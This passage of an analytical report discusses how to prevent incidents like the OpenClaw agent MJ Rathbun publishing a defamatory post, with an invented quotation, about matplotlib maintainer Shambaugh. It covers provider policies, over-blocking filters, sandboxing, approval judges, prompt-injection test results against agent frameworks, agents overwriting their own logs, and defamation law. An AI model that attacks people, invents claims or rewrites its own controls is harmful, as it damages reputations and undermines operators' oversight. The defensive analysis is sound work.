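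At the time of the attack, a slightly older version of the rules was in force, announced in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) and effective from 15 September 2025. Its wording on harassment may have differed. It already had a section on agents, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*, so the company had considered their misuse before OpenClaw existed.

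Anthropic seems to have had larger operations in mind than MJ Rathbun's, which involved one blog, one GitHub account and one target. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples such as harassment campaigns across several platforms or accounts, automated influence operations and mass reporting of people. The list isn't exhaustive, so leaving out single attacks doesn't make them allowed, but monitoring designed to find many coordinated accounts could easily miss them.

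A policy of this kind also depends on the other layers, because the provider has to detect a violation before it can close the account.

### Limits that better filters wouldn't remove

The persona file is part of the system prompt, so the model treats every line in it as coming from the operator, including any line the agent copied from a stranger's post. Training a model to distrust fetched text doesn't solve the problem, because in the next session the line no longer looks like fetched text.

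Dividing work among providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, also limits what each provider can see, especially over days rather than within one session. A single provider may have received every step of the attack, but a company that served the agent only on Monday couldn't have known that it attacked someone on Wednesday. Closing one account would also leave the agent's files intact, so they could be used with another company's model.

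When someone runs an open-weight model at home, no provider sees what the agent does. Shambaugh therefore says that self-regulation by the large laboratories is important but does not help with open models on personal computers.

OpenClaw's developers cannot recall the copies people have installed. They can publish a safer version, but each owner must choose to install it. A more cautious SOUL.md template would probably reach only new agents, because an update that overwrote existing files would erase the personas that owners had written. The MIT licence lets anyone keep distributing the old version.

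### Small risks over many actions

Safeguards also have to work many times a day. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent takes 500 actions a day and that one action in 10,000 is harmful. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act in a day is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

Over 30 days the agent takes 15,000 actions, and the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

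An owner who watched the agent closely for its first day would probably see nothing wrong and might conclude that it was safe to leave alone for a month.

Real actions are not independent, and harmful ones may come in bursts. MJ Rathbun wrote the attack, linked to it under the pull request and then published a second post about the fight. The example has an average of 1.5 harmful acts in 30 days. If they always came in groups of five, there would be an average of 0.3 groups, and the chance of at least one group would be about 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent. The owner would be much less likely to face any harmful acts than if they were independent, but would face at least five if any occurred.

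The risk may also be concentrated in a few agents, because each agent loads its own persona again in every session. Suppose one agent in ten has a combative persona and does harm once in 1,000 actions, while the others never do. The average is still one in 10,000. Over 30 days, almost every combative agent would do some harm, so the chance for an agent picked at random would be about 10 per cent, compared with 78 per cent if every agent had the average rate.

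An agent's memory can make further harm more likely after a first incident. If the agent saves a lesson such as "Fight back" and its rate of harmful acts then rises tenfold, the chance of another harmful act within a day rises from 4.9 to 39 per cent. Correcting the agent's files soon after the first incident would then prevent far more harm than one would estimate by treating incidents as independent.

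### Training a better model

Better training could do more than better filters, because the model has the rejection, the research and the draft in its context. Training could also prevent an attack without making the model refuse to criticise anyone. The worst passage in the post about Shambaugh was the invented quotation, and the persona file contains no instruction to make things up. A consistently honest model could have been as blunt and opinionated as the file required while writing only what it knew. It might then have written an irritating post about matplotlib's rules, which Shambaugh could have answered or ignored.

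The experiments partly support this hope. Newer Claude models almost never tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in simulated hacking challenges, and Claude Opus 4.6 was much less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to cause harm after someone had altered its identity files. However, those tests didn't involve reputations, and the newer models often suspected they were being tested. In the replays of the UK incident, Mythos 5 could recognise when asked that an attack was out of bounds and still carry it out.

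Even a large improvement would leave some incidents. If training made harmful acts a hundred times rarer in the independent example, an agent's chance of committing at least one over 30 days would fall from 78 to about 1.5 per cent. But 100,000 such agents would still commit about 1,500 harmful acts a month, down from 150,000. The improvement would also apply only to agents whose operators chose the better model.

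### Cutting off a framework

A provider can also refuse to serve a whole framework. Anthropic came close to this on 4 April 2026, when it stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had announced the change the day before. Subscribers could still use Claude with OpenClaw if they bought extra usage or paid through an API key, a code that bills each request to an account.

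The reason was money and computing capacity, not anything the agents had done. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes an email to customers in which Anthropic complained of "an outsized strain on our systems". An agent that works around the clock uses far more computing capacity on a flat-rate plan than a person typing questions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) explains that Anthropic also designs its own tools to reuse text the model has already processed. According to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), Cherny had himself submitted changes to help OpenClaw reuse text more efficiently.

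Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features and then locking out open source. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that he pointed out that OpenAI, where he now worked, and several Chinese companies still supported OpenClaw. The Decoder thought his criticism was premature because Anthropic probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic.

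Anthropic soon softened the change, saying in May it would again support outside agent tools on paid plans, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). VentureBeat puts the credit at $20 to $200, depending on the plan. Anthropic paused that arrangement on 15 June, and a notice in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that use through third-party apps still counts towards a subscriber's ordinary limits.

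Anthropic's position was still confusing in November 2026. In *Legal and compliance*, it forbids outside developers to route requests through their users' subscriptions and reserves the right to enforce this without notice, which is hard to reconcile with the June notice. Operators could still pay for each request through an API key throughout, so those willing to do so never lost access.

The episode shows that a provider can single out a framework and change the terms it applies to that framework almost overnight. It could do the same for safety, for example by refusing to serve frameworks that let an agent publish without approval. This would mostly hurt people whose agents sort email and check calendars. Operators who wanted an unsupervised agent could switch providers, unless all the large ones adopted the same rule.

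Theahura, writing in 12 Grams of Carbon, wants the law to require something like this. Theahura asks whether large providers should be allowed to serve arbitrary outside programs at all, and suggests identity checks like those banks run on customers. Such checks would make operators easier to trace and make it harder for them to return after a ban. They would also end anonymous use for many people who had done nothing wrong, and they wouldn't affect anyone running an open-weight model at home.

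### Filters that block too much

Providers can block a whole category of work. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports developers' complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused such work even when a client had commissioned it. One developer called this a blanket rule against games, and the developers found no exemption.

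People doing reverse engineering (working out how a finished product functions) had similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that Claude Code refused to decompile programs and that OpenAI had banned some Codex users for "cyber abuse". One banned user had been studying Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks mostly accidental and promised a fix. Some researchers who check what their devices send to manufacturers began moving to open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider's filter applies.

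A filter for personal attacks would probably make even more mistakes, because attacks are rare and resemble legitimate criticism. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one blog post in 10,000 is an abusive attack, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag on average 0.9 attacks and about 100 harmless posts. The share of flagged posts that were attacks would be

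0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Blocking every flagged post would therefore stop more than a hundred harmless posts for each attack. The provider could instead have the agent ask its owner before publishing a flagged post, which would take the owner of a harmless agent a few seconds. MJ Rathbun's operator usually told the agent not to ask, so the check would have worked only if the operator had read the post.

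### The chatbots that wouldn't discuss the case

Shambaugh thought the chatbots refused to discuss the case because its subject, an AI system's attack on a person, was sensitive. If he was right, providers' filters detected such attacks more readily than the agent's conduct suggests.

The two readers who disagreed, Kim Bruning and a commenter called Boxo McFoxo, blamed the test phrase that people had planted on the agent's GitHub pages to make Claude models stop.

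Their explanation fits the details fairly well. Shambaugh had asked the chatbots to research the case, which would naturally lead them to the agent's pages. The refusals were also sudden, as one would expect if a fixed phrase triggered them. But the phrase works only on Anthropic's models, and Shambaugh wrote of different chatbots without naming them. Bruning also mentioned many prompt injection attempts on the same pages, which might have set off other companies' filters.

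Someone could test these explanations by giving each chatbot a clean written summary of the case, with web access switched off, and asking the same questions. If the chatbots still refused, the subject would be the likely cause. If they answered normally and refused only after opening the agent's pages, the cause would be something on those pages.

Until someone runs that test, the refusals are poor evidence that providers' filters can recognise an attack on someone's reputation. Shambaugh's chatbots were reading about an attack that had already happened, but a useful safeguard would have to act while an agent was writing one. The planted phrase didn't obviously hinder MJ Rathbun either. People may have posted it to stop the agent, but the agent kept submitting code for days, and its operator could use models that don't respond to the phrase.

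## Controls outside the model

A line in a persona file works only if the model follows it, but a file lock or a suspended account works whatever the model writes. The operator, the staff of a platform such as GitHub, a project's maintainers, courts and regulators can apply such controls. The operator has the widest choice because the framework runs on their computer, but they can also switch the framework's controls off.

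### What OpenClaw 2.0 switches on

OpenClaw 2.0 has most of the technical controls a cautious operator would want, but a new installation uses few of them. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes the default as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The agent runs shell commands directly on the operator's machine without requiring approval. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself."

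| Control | New installation | Effect when on |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | Runs the agent's tools in a separate environment, by default without network access |
| Approval of shell commands | Off | Asks a person or a reviewing model about commands that aren't on an approved list |
| Limits on messaging | Off | Keep the agent's messages in the conversation it is already in |
| Read-only workspace | Off | Prevents the agent's tools from changing its files, including SOUL.md |
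| Version history | On, if Git is installed | Keeps earlier versions that someone has saved |
| Login check for network installations | On | Stops a set-up that would open OpenClaw to a network without a login |

Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) describes the login check, which protects the operator from intruders but does not protect the people the agent writes to. Version 2.0 also lets several people share a session, but its developers warn that the sharing controls are not a security boundary.

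Operators can tighten a session by choosing one of the four modes described in OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*. In read-only mode, the agent can read the session's folder but has no editing tools and can't run commands. Guarded mode allows edits inside that folder and asks a person about any command that isn't on the approved list. Workspace mode sends those commands to a language model first, with a person as the fallback. Full mode has no reviewer and no limits on file access.

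OpenClaw's *Policy as code* explains that each approval covers only an exact command, run in a particular folder on files with particular contents. If the agent changes a script after someone has approved it, the framework won't run it. By default, the framework also blocks commands that need approval when it can't reach an approval screen.

Rules about tools are weaker because they match tools by name. Even if an operator forbids the "write" tool, a shell command can still overwrite SOUL.md. OpenClaw relies on the sandbox to limit what a command does. The agent can also ask the framework to change its settings. At the default access level, OpenClaw makes permitted changes without asking for approval. It requires a person's approval only in restricted sessions.

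### Locking the persona file

An operator can lock SOUL.md by turning on the sandbox and making the workspace read-only, but this also stops the agent's tools from writing to the memory files in the same folder. The sandbox's default setting is stricter and gives the tools no access to the real workspace.

To lock only the persona, the operator has to use the operating system's file permissions. The file has to belong to a different account from the one the agent runs under, in a folder where the agent can't delete and replace it. If the agent's account owns the file, marking it read-only isn't enough, because the agent can lift the restriction. The operator has to protect AGENTS.md the same way.

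Isolating an agent doesn't stop it from editing its own persona. NemoClaw, a program from the chip company NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that limits which parts of the computer the agent can reach. The persona file is inside the sandbox, and NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* suggests that owners ask the agent to update it.

Version history lets an owner see what changed and restore an older file, but it doesn't prevent changes. OpenClaw recommends keeping it in a private repository as a backup. An agent that can run shell commands can also alter the history on its own computer, so a copy on another computer is worth having. Logs are worth copying for the same reason. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) examined OpenClaw's code from March 2026 and found that a compromised agent could overwrite or delete its log entries.

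In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, a written approval rule blocked most malicious edits. This is the best evidence that control over edits helps against attackers, though the experiment didn't test hostility.

### Four frameworks under attack

In May 2026, before version 2.0, Pirch and colleagues tested the protections of OpenClaw, IronClaw, NanoBot and NemoClaw by attacking them. The attacker was either someone who could message the agent or someone who had written a malicious skill. The researchers tried each attack up to three times, and a monitor in the operating system recorded whether it reached its goal. They used the recommended default settings where they could, and switched on the sandbox that NanoBot's developers recommend. For each framework, the table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied.

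| What the attack targeted | OpenClaw | IronClaw | NanoBot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Files, settings and passwords a sandbox should protect | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
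| Logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

Sandboxing made the clearest difference. OpenClaw, with its sandbox off, failed all five tests in that group, and NanoBot passed all five.

For someone in Shambaugh's position, outgoing messages matter more. In one test, the attacker got the agent to contact arbitrary people on all four frameworks. OpenClaw 2.0 has settings that limit where an agent sends messages. But unless the operator forbids it, an agent with the message tool can write to other conversations and services, and the settings don't restrict what a shell command can publish.

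Pirch and colleagues argue that software should be secure by default, because choosing stricter settings takes expert knowledge that ordinary users lack. OpenClaw's developers assume an operator who trusts the agent and prefers fewer interruptions. That is reasonable for risks to the operator's own files, but Shambaugh had no say in how MJ Rathbun's operator configured the agent.

Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, declines to give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his own business. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* that "There's no perfectly secure set-up". *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran mainly on the user's own machine and offered the level of security large companies expect.

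### Containers and NanoClaw

NanoClaw, a smaller alternative to OpenClaw, appeared on 31 January 2026. VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues* presents it as a response to alarm about OpenClaw's "permissionless" design. NanoClaw runs every agent in a container, an isolated environment where the agent can access only the folders its owner has shared, and relies mainly on this separation for protection. OpenClaw has an equivalent, but the operator has to turn it on.

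NanoClaw's *Security model* assumes that prompt injection will eventually succeed, so the developers try to leave a compromised agent with "nothing to steal and nowhere to go". But NanoClaw gives containers ordinary internet access by default, so the agent still has somewhere to go unless an operator forces all traffic through a gateway. The gateway holds the agent's passwords and adds them to requests as they pass. NanoClaw leaves this restriction off because it breaks tools that need a direct connection.

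The gateway could limit what an agent does to other people as well as protect the agent's owner. OneCLI, which makes one of the gateways NanoClaw can use, lets operators block requests or limit their number before the gateway adds any password. Blocking an agent's requests to its blog, for example, would keep it from logging in and publishing there.

Docker's software can run each NanoClaw agent in its own small virtual machine, and the company argues that this isolation is a reason to drop constant approval prompts. If an agent damages something inside the virtual machine, the owner can throw the machine away. That takes care of damaged files and programs, but a blog post the agent has published stays public. MJ Rathbun was already running on a virtual machine when it attacked Shambaugh.

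A list of permitted websites would not have helped much either. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?*, NemoClaw intercepts requests to unlisted sites, and its default list includes GitHub. A coding agent needs GitHub, and MJ Rathbun's blog was on GitHub's hosting service.

### Approving public posts

Requiring approval before publication would let a person review each draft, but OpenClaw's approvals cover commands, not the text being published. MJ Rathbun's operator would have learned very little from a prompt about uploading a folder if one of the files contained an accusation. An operator whose agent blogs every day would also be tempted to add the upload command to the approved list, which would stop the prompts.

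Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, where people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Asking for approval only before public posts would greatly reduce the number of requests, and showing the finished text would let the operator judge what the agent is about to publish.

Another option is to have a second model review each action. Ge tested a judge that receives a proposed action a and the original task T:

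Verify(a, T) ∈ {ALLOW, BLOCK}

A language model acting as a judge blocks an action if it doesn't fit the task. In a test of 1,081 sample tool calls, five such judges caught 93.0 to 98.5 per cent of the malicious calls that came from prompt injection or from false entries in a knowledge base. Malicious skills were harder to catch. The attackers in the test didn't know which judge they faced and couldn't adapt to it.

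False alarms are a problem here too. Ge calculates that if one call in a hundred were malicious, only 22.7 per cent of the calls blocked by the best locally run judge would be malicious. Sending operators every blocked call would fatigue them again.

The judge might also have approved the attack on Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, and a post about a closed pull request fits that task. A useful judge would need to check something else, such as whether the post makes claims about a named person that nothing in the session supports, which would have caught the invented quotation.

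### GitHub and the projects on it

GitHub's terms of service don't allow bots to register accounts, but a person can set up a machine account for automated tasks. That person must accept the terms and provide a valid email address, and is responsible for what the account does. MJ Rathbun's operator was therefore answerable to GitHub for the attack. The rule was of little use to Shambaugh, because GitHub doesn't publish the owner's name and an email address need not reveal it.

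Maintainers can limit who takes part in a project. GitHub has long let them temporarily restrict comments and pull requests, for instance to past contributors. In February 2026 it added settings that let a project accept pull requests only from its collaborators, or turn them off. Either setting would have stopped MJ Rathbun from submitting code to matplotlib, but it would also have stopped the beginner for whom Shambaugh had written the issue.

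Several projects besides matplotlib tightened their own rules in early 2026:

- LLVM, a collection of tools for building programming languages, requires a person to review AI-generated code before asking others to do so. Its policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, and reserves good first issues for people working without AI tools.
- The developers of tldraw, a drawing program, began closing pull requests from outside contributors automatically.
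- Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a system called Vouch, in which newcomers need an existing member to vouch for them before they can contribute.

It is hard to find figures on whether these measures reduced the number of agents' pull requests or changed how agents behave. The matplotlib case suggests that a written rule on its own does little, since the project already required a human in the loop and MJ Rathbun submitted its code anyway. A technical limit applies even if the agent never reads the rules. Automatic closure may also spare maintainers some hostility, because no individual decides to close the pull request, although an angry post could still name whoever runs the project.

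None of these measures covers an agent's blog. GitHub can suspend an account or take down a site it hosts, but only after someone complains about a post that is already public.

### Who answers for a defamatory post

Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody is quite sure who is responsible when an agent breaks into a company without human instructions. Defamation law is a somewhat clearer starting point. Broadly, a defamatory statement is a false claim of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation usually must show that the defendant was at least negligent, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

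The operator is the most obvious defendant. An operator who tells an agent to blog and answer people without asking first, and then doesn't read what it writes, looks negligent. If a court treated Shambaugh as a public figure, the case would be harder to win, because an operator who hasn't read a post can hardly know that it is false. It would be easier if the operator had heard about the complaints and still left the post online. Much of the post was also opinion, such as the "little fiefdom" remark, which American law generally protects. A claim based on the invented quotation and the other false details would be stronger.

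OpenClaw's developers are further removed from an agent's posts. The MIT licence disclaims liability, but it doesn't bind a stranger whom an agent defames, because that person never accepted it. The stranger would still have to show that the developers were at fault for one post by one of many thousands of agents. They might argue that OpenClaw invites agents to rewrite their own personas by default, though that is very different from instructing them to attack anyone.

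Providers are in a less certain legal position because their models produce the words. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, after ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement. The court relied partly on warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes, and the one person who saw the accusation didn't believe it. The ruling may not apply to a post on an agent's blog, which has no such warning and can reach thousands of readers.

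In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives hosts strong protection by generally preventing courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users supply. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act protects a host that doesn't know about illegal content, as long as it acts quickly after finding out.

A claimant would therefore probably pursue the operator, whose name may be unknown. American courts allow lawsuits against unnamed defendants and can order a company to hand over account records. This takes money and time, and the records may contain only a disposable email address.

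### Restrictions on use and duties to disclose

Governments have so far restricted where people use OpenClaw more than what its agents may publish. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises warned staff not to install it on office devices, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They were concerned about security, including leaks and deleted data. Official opinion was divided, since a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had held an OpenClaw training session for thousands of people a month earlier. A ban on office computers protects an employer's files but doesn't restrict agents on home computers.

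Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a disclosure rule that has applied since 2 August 2026, requires anyone who supplies an AI system meant to interact with people to design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source software doesn't cover this duty, so it doesn't excuse OpenClaw's developers.

Article 50 also requires deployers, the people or bodies using an AI system, to label AI-generated text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes those using AI for personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist running an agent as "a kind of social experiment" might well fall outside the duty.

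California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it wouldn't cover a dispute about code. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and people who post such content must declare it.

Disclosure would have changed little for Shambaugh, who knew at once that his attacker was an AI agent. It would matter more in a case like the UK test, where the agent used false identities to pressure a maintainer.

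### Shambaugh's proposals

Shambaugh wants agents to identify themselves as AI, operators to be liable for what their agents do, and a way to trace an agent to its owner. Liability depends on the other two, because a court can't hold an operator liable without finding them, and nobody will look for the operator of an account that passes for a person.

In a workable version, each agent's account would carry a visible identifier, like a car's number plate. GitHub or a similar platform would keep the operator's details private unless a court or the platform's complaints staff needed them. Shambaugh could then have asked GitHub to contact the operator on the first day, instead of appealing to an unknown person through a blog.

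Even a private register weakens anonymity. Many programmers contribute under pseudonyms, some because they fear harassment or live under governments that punish them for their work. Hackers steal data from platforms, and officials may demand it for reasons unrelated to defamation. A rule that covered only accounts run by agents would spare most of these programmers. But to enforce it, a platform would have to identify those accounts, and the failures of the timing test on Moltbook show how hard that is from activity alone.

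The rules would be hardest to enforce against the people who most need tracing. An operator planning an attack can leave the agent unlabelled, give false details, use a host in another country or run an open-weight model. The rules would work better on careless operators, because someone who expects to answer for an agent's posts has a reason to read them. MJ Rathbun's operator was careless, by their own account.

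Registration would also burden operators whose agents never deal with strangers. Requiring it only for agents that post in public or submit code to other people's projects would remove most of this burden. Strict liability, under which an operator pays for harm even if they took reasonable care, could discourage careful hobbyists. A negligence standard would be easier on them and would still hold liable an operator who told an agent not to ask before acting.

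### The controls in the matplotlib case

The table applies these controls to the post about Shambaugh, assuming that the operator's account is true and nobody ordered the attack.

| Control | Likely effect on the post | Could the operator switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Locked persona file | Might have prevented it if the agent added the combative lines itself | Yes |
| Version history | None, but it would show when each line appeared | Yes, by deleting it |
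| Approval of the full text before publication | Would have stopped it, if the operator had read it and objected | Yes |
| Container or virtual machine | None, since the agent already ran in one | Yes |
| Blocking the agent's access to its blog | Would have stopped the post there, though not a comment on GitHub | Yes |
| Pull requests from collaborators only | Would have removed the dispute that led to it | No |
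| Suspension by GitHub | Could have removed it and stopped the agent's activity there afterwards | No |
| Registered ownership | None directly, but it could have identified the operator | No, but they could give false details |
| Operator liability | Might have made the operator more careful | No, but they could stay hidden |
| Label identifying the agent as AI | None, since Shambaugh already knew | Yes, where nobody checks |

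Only the operator had controls that could have stopped the text before publication. The matplotlib maintainers could have avoided the dispute by excluding newcomers, but that would have hurt the project, and the agent might then have had the same dispute with another project.

If the operator did order the attack, requiring human approval would not have stopped it, because the operator would have approved the post. Shambaugh would then have had to rely on GitHub's power to remove the post and a court's power to find the operator.

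Changing the defaults could do more than new law to restrain careless operators. If OpenClaw had required approval for public posts by default, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had to turn that requirement off, and they might have, given their instruction "you respond, dont ask me". Other operators would have left it on. The default would also help a court, because an operator who had disabled it could hardly claim that nobody had warned them.
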